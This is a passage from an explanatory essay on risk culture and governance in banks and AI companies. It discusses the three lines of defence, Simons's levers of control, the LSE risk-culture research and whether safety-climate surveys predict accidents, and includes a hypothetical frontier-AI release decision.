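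Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, found a similar divide. Banks that set up risk committees voluntarily before the Act had lower risk on some measures, especially if members had risk expertise, while banks that the Act forced to set one up saw no reduction. Perhaps the banks that volunteered knew they needed a committee, or were more careful to begin with. Committee chairs interviewed for the study described active monitoring rather than rubber-stamping, but the chairs of bank committees estimated that regulatory matters took up about half of their meeting time. Regulatory duties, which outsiders can check, may crowd out more useful work that is harder to check.

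Appointing a risk officer could even increase risk-taking and weaken the norms the role was supposed to support. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, argued that chief risk officers encouraged banks to use new and risky derivatives, because the officers aimed to maximise returns for a given level of risk rather than to minimise risk. Pernell told the University of Toronto that the appointments may also have led other managers to police themselves less, because someone else seemed to be handling the problem.

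### Three lines at AI companies

Schuett (2023) made the first substantial case for structural lines of defence in AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, having found no earlier proposal detailed enough for a company to follow. The first line would be the research and product teams, under executives such as the chief technology officer. They would test models for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find and protect the models from theft. The second line would be a risk team under a chief risk officer, together with legal and compliance staff, who would help and challenge the researchers. Internal audit would be the third line and report directly to the board.

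Many AI companies already had safety, ethics and policy teams, but Schuett advised against using them as the second line because such teams rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management.

Schuett expected three benefits from the lines of defence model. Assigning each risk to someone would expose gaps, such as a danger that two teams each believe the other is handling. Internal auditors would discover practices that look good on paper but don't work. And the board would have a source of information other than the executives it oversees, which matters because most directors work part-time. External auditors could provide some of this, but Schuett noted that they may lack context, may not be shown sensitive research, and usually assess a company at only one point in time. To the objection that capable and willing people matter more than the model, he replied that a company needs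 both.

Schuett acknowledged that he found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk, although 75% of internal auditors in a 2015 survey said their organisations followed it. Ellul and Yerramilli's study doesn't provide that evidence, because their index covers the risk officer and the board committee but not internal audit. The study also measures losses to a bank's shareholders, whereas Schuett was concerned with harm to society. A company that doesn't suffer all the harm from an accident has less reason to prevent one, so the argument from incentives may be stronger for AI companies than for banks, even though the evidence is weaker.

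In 2023 Schuett saw no sign that any leading AI company had adopted the model, although the large technology companies had internal auditors. *Transforming risk governance at frontier AI companies*, a report by Ben Robinson and James Ginns, later applied the three lines to the most advanced developers. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* includes a looser proposal that developers could maintain distinct AI risk functions and formal routes for escalating concerns. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) concentrated on the third line, which they thought had received too little attention compared with external evaluations. They proposed a chief audit executive inside the company, with both internal and outside staff doing the work.

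Companies have been more willing to publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and some of these documents provide for oversight by the board or third parties. A framework can therefore contain parts of the three lines without the full model. Outsiders have begun to check for those parts. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and risk governance is one of the four areas it assesses. Such an assessment covers a company's written commitments, but it is harder to establish from a published document whether the company's risk staff could delay a model's release.

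## The case for combining shared beliefs with formal controls

A bank that relies only on its traders' values cannot stop traders who don't share them. Formal controls may also bring little benefit if, for example, a bank appoints a risk officer only because the law requires it. Robert Simons, a professor at Harvard Business School, thought managers needed both shared values and formal controls, and tried to work out how to combine them. He described four "levers of control" in his book *Levers of Control* (1994) and then in a shorter article, *Control in an Age of Empowerment* (1995).

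Simons was writing for companies that want their staff to use initiative. One of his examples of what can go wrong was Kidder Peabody, a Wall Street firm that lost $350 million after a trader allegedly booked fictitious profits. Managers can guard against such failures by telling people exactly how to do their jobs and watching them constantly, and Simons thought this still worked in casinos and nuclear power plants. In a company that depends on new ideas, though, it would also discourage people from coming up with them.

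### The four levers

A belief system is a formal statement of what an organisation values, such as a mission statement or credo, together with whatever managers do to keep people thinking about it. It helps staff when no rule covers their situation. Senior managers at Johnson & Johnson, for example, regularly reviewed the company's credo with their subordinates, and Simons believed that this guided the company's search for solutions during the Tylenol crisis, when someone had poisoned bottles of its painkiller. But these statements are deliberately vague, because they have to appeal to staff in very different jobs, from salespeople to clerks. Staff become cynical if they see executives ignoring them, and even staff who believe in the statements may not know what limits apply when acting on them.

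A boundary system sets out what staff must not do. Simons preferred prohibitions to instructions because they leave people free to try anything else. He described a construction company that barred its managers from working in countries where business required bribes. It also kept a "turkey list" of projects that had lost money, such as sewage plants.

The weakness of boundaries is that companies often write them after a scandal. General Electric adopted its codes on improper payments, price fixing and government contracts after a separate crisis in each area. Such boundaries cover dangers the company already knows about and give nobody a reason to look for new ones.

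Boundaries also need enforcement. *Management control systems across different modes of innovation* (Bedford, 2015), a survey of Australian firms, measured boundary systems partly by asking whether managers punished forbidden risk-taking "irrespective of the outcome". The UBS desk had a limit but would have scored badly on that question, because Kweku Adoboli's manager congratulated him on a profitable breach.

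Diagnostic controls compare results with targets, so managers need to step in only when something is off course. Budgets and profit plans usually work this way, as does the evening check of a trading desk's positions against its limit. But people under pressure to reach a number may falsify it. The retailer Nordstrom tracked its salespeople's sales per hour, and some of them claimed that supervisors had pressed them to under-report their hours. Settling the claims cost more than $15 million. Simons also followed ten new chief executives, many of whom began by setting demanding targets. Several of their division managers responded with false accounting entries, and one retail company then used the false figures to decide how much stock to hold.

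Interactive controls are regular, face-to-face discussions between senior managers and their subordinates about what new information means for the company's plans. At Pepsico, 60 or 70 people worked on the latest market-share figures each week because they knew senior managers would ask about them. The same budget can be diagnostic in one company, where executives glance at the exceptions, and interactive in another, where they argue about the assumptions. Interactive control takes up a lot of senior managers' time, so Simons reserved it for the uncertainties that worried them most. Bedford added that endless debate about what a target means makes people take it less seriously.

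All four levers are formal. A belief system consists of documents and meetings, and a company can have one even if hardly anyone holds the beliefs. Simons later added that every company needs traditional internal controls, whatever its strategy. These include separating duties, restricting access to critical information and employing enough internal auditors. Most of what banks call the lines of defence consists of such controls, so Simons meant companies to use his levers in addition to a structure of this kind.

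### Why the levers should oppose one another

Belief systems and interactive discussions encourage people to search for opportunities and threats, whereas boundaries and diagnostic controls limit the search. Simons argued that a company benefits from the "dynamic tension" between beliefs and boundaries. For example, a salesperson inspired by a promise of the best service in the world might agree to anything a customer asks unless the company forbids certain promises. But a list of forbidden promises alone would give the salesperson no particular reason to help the customer.

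Diagnostic and interactive controls oppose each other in a similar way. Diagnostic controls, such as targets, hold people to the current plan, while interactive controls, such as discussions of new information, may show that the plan is out of date. Without these discussions, a company could carry out a bad plan efficiently, and without targets it might change its plans so often that it never finishes anything.

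On Simons's account, a more inspiring credo makes good boundaries more necessary, because staff will try more things. Demanding targets have the same effect, since they tempt people to bend the rules. This is a stronger claim than saying that a company should have all four levers. It implies that an excellent credo cannot make up for weak boundaries, as it could if the levers' effects simply added up.

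### Illustration: whether to release an AI model

In this hypothetical example, an AI developer's mission statement commits it to building AI that benefits the public without endangering it. Under its written stop threshold, the company will not release a model that can complete more than 20 of 100 test tasks resembling steps in a serious cyberattack. Its evaluators test a new model, which completes 17. Every two weeks, the company's leaders meet the evaluators to discuss the results and what the tests might be missing.

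At this fortnight's review, an evaluator mentions that the model had only an hour for each task. The leaders ask for a second run with a full day per task, and the model completes 24. The company therefore delays the release while its engineers work on safeguards.

Without a mission statement, the company would still have the threshold, the test and the review, but the evaluators would know only that the model must not score above 20. An evaluator might realise that an hour is too short and keep quiet, because 17 is a pass and nobody has said the job involves anything more. Staff might also ignore a danger that the threshold doesn't cover, such as a model that is unusually good at manipulating lonely users.

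Without the stop threshold, the leaders would learn that the model completes 24 tasks and then argue about whether 24 is too many. If a competitor were about to launch, some leaders might sincerely believe that an early release would serve the mission because the revenue would pay for safety research. Once they had released a model that scored 24, a score of 29 for the next model might not look much worse.

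Without the evaluation results, the company would have a rule about 20 tasks but not know whether the model can complete 5 or 50. The leaders would probably rely on a few demonstrations and the opinion of whoever sounded most confident. Without the review, someone would enter 17 on a form, see that it is less than 20, and approve the release, and the leaders would never hear about the one-hour limit.

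The company could have all four levers and still make a bad decision. If the evaluators report to an executive whose bonus depends on the launch, they may choose tasks the model is more likely to fail, or the executive may raise the threshold to 30 the night before. Simons's remedy is internal controls, which in practice means keeping the people who run the test or can change the threshold separate from those who gain from the release.

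### The risk exposure calculator

Simons thought that success creates pressures that make errors and fraud more likely. In *How Risky Is Your Company?* (1999), he gave managers a rough way to measure these pressures, the risk exposure calculator. Managers score nine sources of pressure from 1 (low) to 5 (high) and add up the scores. A total of 9 to 20 puts the company in the "safety zone", 21 to 34 in the "caution zone", and 35 to 45 in the "danger zone".

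Simons advised companies to collect scores from people at different levels, because in his experience those at the very top were less aware of the risks. The table shows invented scores for a fast-growing derivatives business, first from its executives and then from its junior traders.

| Source of pressure | Executives | Junior traders |
|---|---|---|
| **Growth** | | |
| Pressure to perform | 4 | 5 |
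| Speed of expansion | 4 | 4 |
| Inexperience of key staff | 2 | 3 |
| **Culture** | | |
| Rewards for entrepreneurial risk-taking | 4 | 4 |
| Executives' resistance to bad news | 1 | 5 |
| Internal competition | 3 | 4 |
| **Information management** | | |
| Complexity and speed of transactions | 3 | 4 |
| Gaps in performance measures | 2 | 3 |
| Decentralised decision-making | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **25** | **34** |

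Both totals are in the caution zone, but the traders' total is one point below the danger zone. The traders scored growth at 12 out of 15 and culture at 13, and Simons considered high scores in two of the three groups worrying even when the total was below 35. The two totals differ by nine points, and four of those come from the scores for executives' resistance to bad news, which executives are badly placed to judge.

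Simons estimated that Kidder Peabody would have scored close to the maximum of 45. Its star trader, Joseph Jett, had no experience with the specialised bonds he traded. He received a $9 million bonus, and colleagues who questioned his profits were soon silenced. But Simons made this estimate after the firm collapsed, when it was easy to see which pressures had mattered.

Managers from hundreds of companies had tried the calculator on Simons's courses, but he didn't report whether companies with high scores went on to lose more money. He also didn't explain why all nine pressures should count equally, or why a score of 35 should mark the start of danger. He called the results directional, and they are probably most useful for prompting debate between executives and traders. He suggested that a company in the safety zone might want to take a few more risks, which may be reasonable for a business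 with an appetite for risk but would be worrying advice for a nuclear plant.

### Do the levers strengthen one another?

The best-known survey of the whole framework, Widener's *An empirical analysis of the levers of control framework* (2007), used answers from 122 chief financial officers. Widener found that the levers were closely connected, and that companies that emphasized belief systems more also tended to use the other three more. She found benefits from using performance measures both diagnostically and interactively, although interactive use took more of managers' attention. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Research Note on the Levers of Control Framework in Management Accounting*, repeated the survey outside the United States and got mostly consistent results.

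Companies that use two levers together don't necessarily gain from the combination. A large company may have both a credo and a code of conduct just because large companies produce a lot of documents. To test Simons's claim, researchers have to check whether one lever brings a larger benefit when the other is strong.

Bedford surveyed one senior manager at each of 400 Australian firms. He sorted the firms by the kind of innovation they pursued and tested three of the groups. Eighty concentrated on improving existing products, 61 on developing new ones, and 105 tried to do both.

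In the first group, firms that made more use of diagnostic controls and boundaries reported better performance. In the second, only interactive controls were reliably linked to better performance. Neither group showed any sign that one lever increased the benefit of another, so the levers' effects seemed merely additive for these firms.

In the 105 firms that pursued both kinds of innovation, diagnostic and interactive controls did strengthen each other, which is closer to Simons's description. Bedford also tested whether the balance between the two mattered, as distinct from how heavily firms used them. A firm that scores 7 for diagnostic and 5 for interactive control uses the pair more than a firm that scores 5 for both, but it is less balanced. Heavy joint use and good balance were each associated with better performance, although the evidence for both became weaker when Bedford tested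 them together.

Bedford did not find that beliefs and boundaries, the yang and yin of Simons's framework, strengthened each other in any of the three groups of firms. This result counts against citing the framework as proof that shared beliefs and formal limits work best together. However, the groups were small, so Bedford could have missed a modest effect. He also found weak evidence that belief systems helped on their own in the firms pursuing both kinds of innovation.

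His measure of performance is a bigger problem for anyone interested in risk, because a bank quietly building up tail risk would have scored very well on it. The managers who described their firm's controls also rated its profits, sales growth and market share against competitors' over the past year.

In *Tone from the top in risk management*, Braumann, Grabner and Posch (2020) examined risk awareness within companies, an outcome closer to risk culture. Braumann told Aarhus University that this awareness arises when all employees reflect together on how their behaviour relates to the firm's risks. Tone from the top was more strongly linked to risk awareness in firms where managers used budgets and performance measures interactively, especially if the business environment was uncertain. This fits the idea that staff take a leader's words about risk more seriously if the leader also joins discussions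 of the figures.

Tone from the top and diagnostic controls strengthened each other when environmental uncertainty was low, but acted as substitutes when it was high, so more of one made the other matter less. Perhaps targets set in advance are less useful when nobody can predict what will happen. The result under high uncertainty gives some support to the view that culture can replace structure, but only for one kind of control, and the survey can't show that either tone or controls caused risk awareness. Braumann and colleagues did not test whether a firm with the right tone could do without trading limits or internal auditors.

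Surveys also reveal little about how managers keep the levers in balance. *Creating dynamic tensions through a balanced use of management control systems* (Mundy, 2010) is a case study of senior managers who were trying to both direct and empower their staff. Their success depended on whether the controls were consistent with one another and followed a logical progression, which controls the organisation had tended to use in the past, and whether one lever dominated or managers suppressed another. A company that has always run on targets may therefore find it hard to add open discussion, even if its leaders say they want it. A single case can't show how common these difficulties are.

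### Disagreement over definitions

Researchers have had trouble agreeing on what counts as each lever. Bedford thought that Widener's questions covered only some of the defining features of beliefs and boundaries, so he wrote more. If two surveys give conflicting results on whether beliefs and boundaries strengthen each other, they may simply have measured different things.

Tessier and Otley (2012), in *A Conceptual Development of Simons’ Levers of Control Framework*, traced the problem to Simons's vague and ambiguous definitions. A boundary system, for instance, is a set of rules, whereas "interactive" describes how managers use a system, so a single control could be both. They proposed four systems instead, none of which is a separate belief system. Two cover performance and two cover boundaries, and each pair has one system for strategy and one for daily operations. Managers can use any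 of the four diagnostically or interactively, to enable people or to constrain them, and with rewards or punishments attached.

They also distinguished what managers intend by a control from how employees perceive it. A researcher who asked only UBS managers about the desk's limits might have recorded a boundary system that barely existed for the traders.

Curtis, Lillis and Sweeney (2017), in *Simons' Levers of Control Framework*, agreed that inconsistent measurement had held the research back, but they wanted to keep the original framework. They went back to Simons's writings to find its conceptual core and proposed that researchers base their definitions on it, which would make new surveys easier to compare. For the study of risk culture, though, Tessier and Otley's distinction between intention and perception may be more useful, since a limit that depends on traders' cooperation works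 only if they believe managers will enforce it.

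## The case that culture cannot be managed to order

Managers can't choose how their staff will interpret the limits and training courses they introduce, so sceptics conclude that nobody can adjust a culture the way a bank might lower a trading limit from $100 million to $80 million. Their main evidence from finance is a London School of Economics (LSE) project in which Michael Power, Simon Ashby and Tommaso Palermo studied firms trying to change their risk cultures.

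### Organic and engineered programmes

Over 18 months, Power and colleagues held more than 60 interviews, focus groups and workshops, mostly with senior risk staff at banks and insurers in the UK. They also interviewed regulators and consultants, surveyed members of two professional bodies, and visited an airline and a large industrial company for comparison. They chose not to define risk culture in advance so they could see what firms did in its name. However, the researchers entered most firms through the risk department, so they learned little about how traders and underwriters received the risk culture programmes.

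They sorted the programmes into two types. A firm runs an organic programme for itself over several years, using information it already has and a lot of conversation between risk staff and the business. At one insurer, a risk manager looked for pay reviews, training courses and staff surveys that already affected how people handled risk, and tried to align them. An engineered programme usually starts with a consultant or regulator, aims for quick change, and relies on metrics and incentives. One bank scored its front-office managers every quarter on risk culture measures, and managers who missed their targets could lose pay or promotion.

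Many firms mixed the two approaches, and the researchers declined to call either better. The bank's scoring scheme also had an organic side effect, because the person running it became involved in other important projects and got to know more of the business.

Power and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that a firm can design a culture and then build it. First, the culture keeps changing while the programme runs, as people join, retire and move between jobs. A bank that hires a whole team from a competitor also acquires that team's habits, which it may know little about. Second, measuring a culture affects what people pay attention to. Managers who receive a culture score may focus on raising the score rather than on the discussions of risk it was meant to prompt.

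### The reply to the FSB

The three researchers sent a critical reply when the FSB consulted on its draft guidance. They welcomed the FSB's refusal to define a good culture and agreed that supervisors should think about the subject. But they feared that supervisors would damage some of the cultures they were trying to improve.

Record-keeping risked displacing the behaviour it was supposed to record. Staff at one insurer complained that the paperwork for Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers, was making underwriters more cautious. The firm had lost employees to jobs that guaranteed them no Solvency II work. At another insurer, the chief risk officer observed that secretarial skills mattered more and more because regulators wanted good minutes. At the airline studied for comparison, when the regulator asked for a particular measure, the number of reported events could jump because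 staff had misclassified them.

Regulated firms have an obvious interest in complaining about paperwork, and Power and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about it in their report. They accepted that written records can preserve a firm's memory and make people debate a decision properly, but they pointed out that some banks took reckless risks in the mid-1990s despite strict documentation requirements.

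A second danger was that firms that document well would look sounder than they are, which the researchers called the paradox of formalisation. Consultants told one insurer that it had embedded risk management very well in its business but was not good at writing things down. A supervisor who relied on documents might rank this insurer below a careless competitor that kept excellent minutes. The FSB's advice to consider a bank's willingness to document its culture makes this mistake more likely.

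The supervisor can't take a firm's word that its risk culture is good, because a firm with good undocumented habits and a firm with bad ones will both report that their culture is fine. One consultant in the study conceded that an unwritten risk culture can be good but that nobody can assess how robust it is.

The researchers partly addressed this by asking more concrete questions. Almost any executive can say they are committed to the bank's risk appetite and produce a document to prove it. They will find it harder to bluff when a supervisor asks whether the risk department leads or follows changes to the bank's limits.

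In their reply, the researchers also accused regulators and consultants of mistaking caution for soundness. They challenged the FSB to describe a bank that takes aggressive risks and still has a sound risk culture by the FSB's own indicators. Such a bank would have clear values and accountabilities, and its staff, shareholders and regulators would all understand how much risk it meant to take. If society did not want the bank to exist, the disagreement would be about risk appetite, and calling its culture bad would obscure this.

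This distinction is useful, and some insurers had reason to distrust supervisors' idea of soundness. They recalled with amusement that before the crisis they had been pressured to adopt the kind of risk models banks used. But the researchers also claimed that high risks are acceptable if the returns are sufficient. That is less convincing for a large bank, because its shareholders collect the returns while taxpayers may have to cover the losses.

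They objected to an independent second line because a risk officer who stays out of business decisions may hear about a new product only after the business has committed to it. Many risk managers in the study found that business managers became more open with them the more they worked together. At the airline, several members of the safety department were former pilots, some of whom still flew, and they worked very closely with operational staff. The researchers suggested that strict separation might be a symptom of a culture with little trust, and advised supervisors to treat the three lines as a rough template.

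The airline is an imperfect model for a bank, because a pilot who ignores a safety problem risks their own life, while a trader can collect several years of bonuses before a bad position fails. Power and colleagues also cited HBOS as a bank that collapsed despite a centralised risk department, but the same report lists it among banks whose problems came partly from a fragmented risk department. Their interviews are good evidence that independence has drawbacks, but not that they are worse than the drawbacks of having risk officers whom the business has captured.

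### How surveys replaced conversations

The researchers kept following firms until the end of 2015, by which time surveys and metrics had replaced many of the organic programmes. In *Navigating Institutional Complexity*, Palermo, Power and Ashby (2016) describe this change most fully at an international insurer they call Alpha.

In 2011 Alpha's internal auditors criticised the contribution of its risk department. Managers there thought that risk management had come to focus too much on complying with frameworks, and they wanted people to discuss risk when making everyday decisions. They introduced new policies, compulsory training and a web game with a fictional character, which some staff loved and others found childish.

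In the second half of 2012 one risk manager took charge of the work. The manager doubted that a large culture survey would succeed at Alpha, and instead used informal contacts to try to connect what the firm was already doing, while also handling a lot of other work. By early 2013 the manager still lacked full support, and colleagues were concerned that nothing visible was happening.

The breakthrough came later that year, when the human resources department included risk questions in its staff engagement survey and combined some of the results into an index. By 2015 Alpha was using the index alongside reviews of major business decisions, and someone could lose their entire bonus for seriously bad risk management. The risk manager mentioned a senior colleague who had to leave partly because of a poor tone from the top.

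The meaning of "risk culture" at Alpha had changed. At first it covered many connected things, such as whether people admitted mistakes and whether they trusted the risk department. By the end it was largely something Alpha could measure with a fixed set of questions and compare between business units. The purpose of the culture work had changed too. Early on, managers worried that pressure to meet sales targets might lead staff to ignore risks, whereas a human resources manager later presented the work as a way to "drive high performance". An improvement in risk culture reported in 2015 would therefore not have meant the same thing as one reported in 2012.

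Similar changes happened at another insurer and at a large bank. Risk managers at the insurer discussed the results of a short questionnaire with senior staff, and the chief executive called one of the discussions thought-provoking. Internal audit then criticised the lack of clear targets, and a new team set out to develop metrics. The bank had created an oversight group that could investigate any part of the business, but the bank had trouble explaining to regulators where the group fitted among the lines of responsibility. The bank shifted its attention to incentives for branch staff.

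Palermo's explanation, in LSE Business Review's *The risk culture in financial institutions needs fixing, but how?* (2016), is that informal work helps people make sense of the confusion after a crisis, but sooner or later someone asks for tangible evidence, and informal work produces little. The main study's survey of insurance professionals fits this account. Respondents rated regulatory requirements an average of 5.2 as a driver of risk culture programmes, and losses and organisational crises 4.2, on a scale where 7 meant strong agreement.

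Palermo thought that starting organically could make later surveys more useful, and that people who balanced the two approaches would probably keep or extend their influence in the firm. This advice concerns the position of risk managers, and following it may or may not make the firm safer.

The Alpha case also does not show that engineered programmes are worse. Palermo and colleagues wrote that they were "not romantics of the organic", and they had no measure of whether Alpha took better risks in 2015 than in 2012. Losing a bonus may well influence a manager more than a friendly conversation with the risk department. But once pay depends partly on a survey, managers have a reason to improve the answers, so a rising index is weaker evidence that staff have become more willing to report problems.

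### Silbey on power and structure

Sociologists had raised a broader objection in the older debate about safety culture. In *Talking about safety and culture*, Susan Silbey of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology counted more than 2,250 articles from 2000 to 2007 that mentioned the term, compared with 570 in the previous decade. Writers used the term both to explain accidents and to recommend improvements.

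In *Taming Prometheus*, Silbey (2009) found three ideas of culture in discussions of safety. Some writers treat culture as an attitude that causes people to behave safely, and others as a feature of organisations that managers can engineer. A third group, with whom Silbey sided, sees it as emerging from people's dealings with one another and as something nobody can fully determine. On this view, culture is both a product of what people do and the setting in which they do it, so a manager can't treat it as a separate cause and strengthen it to improve safety.

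Silbey's political criticism was that talk of safety culture tends to make the lowest-status workers responsible for accidents, while neglecting inequalities of power and conflicts of interest. Someone looking for a cultural cause might conclude that the junior UBS employee who failed to challenge Kweku Adoboli's figures needed a more questioning attitude. An investigator following Silbey would ask why such a junior person had to confront a trader, and whether anyone senior would have backed a refusal. Freddie Mac's risk manager did speak up, so the problem there was his lack of power.

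The charge of blaming junior workers applies less to banking reform, because Dudley and the FSB put much of the responsibility on leaders. But a board can discuss the tone it sets at length without giving the chief risk officer a veto.

Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2016) added that researchers risk losing analytic rigour when they narrow culture to safety culture. For instance, a safety questionnaire might not cover who gets promoted, although staff learn a great deal from promotions about which risks their managers will tolerate.

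*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies a similar criticism to AI. It warns that "culture is not an operating system", because an organisation cannot install the elements of a safety culture with a predictable effect on risk. But it accepts that organisations can cultivate safer norms through training, incentives and well-tested procedures. It cites research on high-reliability organisations, which sometimes stay safe with unreliable equipment because their staff actively manage its weaknesses.

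### Firms that worked well with supervisors

The LSE project itself contains some of the best evidence against the sceptics. Alongside the frustrated firms, mostly insurers, Power and colleagues found a co-operative group, mostly banks, whose approach was much closer to the FSB's draft. Someone at one bank said that regulators had given risk staff the tools they had always wanted. At another, regulation helped some teams argue for investment in technology.

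The airline went further and gave its regulator direct access to screenshots from its internal safety reporting system. It respected the regulator's officials, who included former pilots. An organisation can evidently open its records to a supervisor without staff seeing this as a threat, at least where the two sides trust each other. But the researchers recorded how firms felt about supervision and did not test whether the co-operative firms took better risks. British banks also had little choice about co-operating so soon after the crisis.

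The other good reply is that doing nothing also shapes culture. UBS taught its traders that limits were unimportant through pay rises and bonuses, without needing a programme to do it. If a board leaves culture alone for fear of distorting it, staff will go on learning from whatever the firm already rewards. Power and colleagues accepted much of this. They argued that a firm's choice of whether and how to measure its culture affects that culture, and they mainly recommended that firms make such choices deliberately.

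They also described an older study of a British railway whose chief executive appointed "business managers" outside the main hierarchy and let their role evolve. The managers began with only a vague idea of running the railway as a business, but over time they used the accounting systems to gain a say in decisions, and the idea took hold. The chief executive had set out to change the organisation and succeeded without a detailed plan of the result.

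Boards can still do a good deal. At one insurer in the LSE study, staff regarded it as completely unacceptable to exceed an authorised limit, even at a profit. Another firm could adopt and enforce the same rule tomorrow, but it would be much harder to predict whether its underwriters would then report a danger that no limit covered.

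## Do culture surveys predict accidents and losses?

By 2015 the insurer Alpha had a risk culture index based on its staff survey. A board or supervisor would want a unit's low score on such an index to predict more accidents or larger losses there later, which researchers call predictive validity. Researchers have tested this mostly in workplaces such as factories and nuclear plants, where minor injuries and faults happen often enough to count. There is less evidence from banks.

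### How answers become a score

The survey of American nuclear plants in Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, shows how researchers build a score. The team began with 110 statements, such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals", which staff rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They searched a random half of the responses for groups of statements that the same person tended to rate similarly, and found nine themes, including management commitment to safety, willingness to raise concerns, and training quality. They dropped 50 statements that confused people, repeated others or had little to do with the rest, and used the other half of the responses to check that the nine themes still fitted.

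A plant's score is the average of its staff's answers, but an average can hide disagreement. Suppose the six traders on an equities desk and the six on a bond desk rate, from 1 to 7, whether their manager takes limits seriously. The equities traders answer 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5, and the bond traders answer 2, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 6. Both desks average 4, but the bond traders have no shared view.

A common index of agreement compares the spread of the answers with the spread that random answers would produce. It is 1 if everyone agrees and about 0 if the answers vary as much as random ones. The equities desk scores 0.9 and the bond desk 0.1. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009), a review of research on accidents, accepted an average of individual answers as a group's climate only if the group's members agreed well enough, which typically meant an index of at least 0.7.

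The score can also only distinguish groups that differ from one another. Morrow and colleagues' published figures imply that only about 6% of the variation in people's overall scores lay between plants, and the rest lay between people at the same plant. With 46 respondents per plant on average, many of these individual differences cancelled out, so the overall plant averages were stable enough to use. By the same test, only four of the nine themes had stable enough plant averages.

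A survey can pass all these checks and still fail to predict accidents or losses, because staff who agree with one another may all be wrong about how safe their workplace is.

### Injuries before and after the survey

Researchers usually express the link between safety climate and injuries as a correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. A negative correlation means that workplaces with a better safety climate tend to have fewer injuries, and a correlation near zero means little or no link.

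Christian and colleagues combined results from 90 studies. The correlation between a worker's own view of the safety climate and that worker's accidents and injuries was only −0.14, based on 27 results covering about 27,600 people. The correlation between a group's average view and the group's accidents was stronger, at −0.39, based on 13 results covering 421 groups. They had expected this difference, because people are unlikely to agree about the climate unless something real in their workplace leads them to. Both figures are corrected for random measurement error. Without the correction, the group correlation was −0.34, which is closer to what someone using a real survey would see.

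Only 12 of the 90 studies followed workplaces over time. In much of this research, staff described the climate after the injuries had happened. A worker who recently saw a colleague lose a finger will probably rate safety lower, so a low score may be a result of the accident rather than a predictor of it.

*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated studies by whether researchers measured a group's safety climate before or after the injuries occurred. The correlation was −0.24 when climate was measured first (11 results) and −0.29 when the injuries came first (10 results). Injuries predicted climate slightly better than climate predicted injuries, but the difference could easily be chance. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke found the opposite pattern, −0.33 for later injuries and −0.22 for earlier ones, but it combined results for individuals and groups.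 Climate and injuries probably affect each other.

The correlation also varies widely around the average of −0.24. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation in a particular setting could be anywhere from −0.65 to +0.18, so in some workplaces a good score may not predict fewer injuries. The link was weaker in studies that counted injuries over a longer period after the survey. These studies counted injuries for about nine months on average, so they give little support for using a survey to forecast the next five years.

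Some questions predicted injuries better than others. Staff's ratings of their managers' commitment to safety correlated at −0.30 with later injuries, fairly consistently across ten results. Favourable views of safety procedures went with slightly more injuries later (+0.19), but with only four results this may well be chance. Many questionnaires also ask how dangerous the job is. Roofers get hurt more often than clerks whatever their managers think about safety, so these questions can make a questionnaire look better at measuring climate than it is.

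Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin studied the links between safety climate and accidents over five years. According to Morrow and colleagues' summary, a group's safety climate predicted its members' motivation to work safely, which influenced their behaviour. Behaviour predicted accidents in the following year, but climate did not. If climate works only through behaviour, some of its effect is lost at each step, and observing how people work may predict accidents better than asking them about the climate.

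### Sixty-three nuclear sites

Morrow and colleagues had better records than most researchers. Two of them worked for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and one for the industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. In the summer of 2010 they invited 6,333 randomly chosen staff to take the survey and kept 2,876 responses from 63 sites, 97% of the operating plants in the country. They compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011.

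An asterisk in the table marks a correlation that passes the usual 5% test, meaning that if there were no real link, one at least as strong would appear less than 5% of the time.

| Measure of performance | Same year (2010) | Next year (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Concerns that staff reported to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings that suggest a wider problem | −0.39* | −0.20 |
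| Findings of this kind about human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Findings of this kind about spotting and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Recurring problems that the site was not dealing with well | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Rate of events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Power lost through unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
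| Staff accidents | +0.01 | −0.25 |

Thirteen of the 22 correlations pass the test, while about one would pass by luck alone. The 13 are not independent, however, because several of the measures overlap. The average correlation for the overall score was about the same in both years (−0.26 and −0.27), although Morrow and colleagues thought the links were generally stronger and more consistent within the same year.

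Survey scores were linked to the level of NRC oversight only in the following year. The researchers suggested that low scores may reflect problems that are starting to add up, and that the regulator responds only later if the site doesn't deal with them. An assessor would want that kind of warning. But a site with many faults in 2010 may well have had many in 2011 too, and its staff would have known about the 2010 faults when they answered the survey. The researchers didn't test whether the survey improved on a forecast made from the 2010 records alone. A regulator already has those records, so a survey that only repeats them would add little to a forecast.

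Staff accidents were the only measure with no significant link in either year, although the 2011 result fell just short of significance. Morrow and colleagues concluded that accident rates might be less relevant to a plant's culture than the other measures. This makes it harder to apply research on workplace injuries to larger dangers, since a plant that prevents falls from ladders may not be equally good at keeping its reactor safe.

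### What −0.3 means for one plant

A correlation of −0.2 or −0.3 is useful for comparing many workplaces but not for judging one. In a hypothetical industry, the average plant has 10 minor accidents a year and 95% of plants have between 2 and 18. An assessor visits a plant whose culture score is one standard deviation below average, lower than the scores of about five plants in six.

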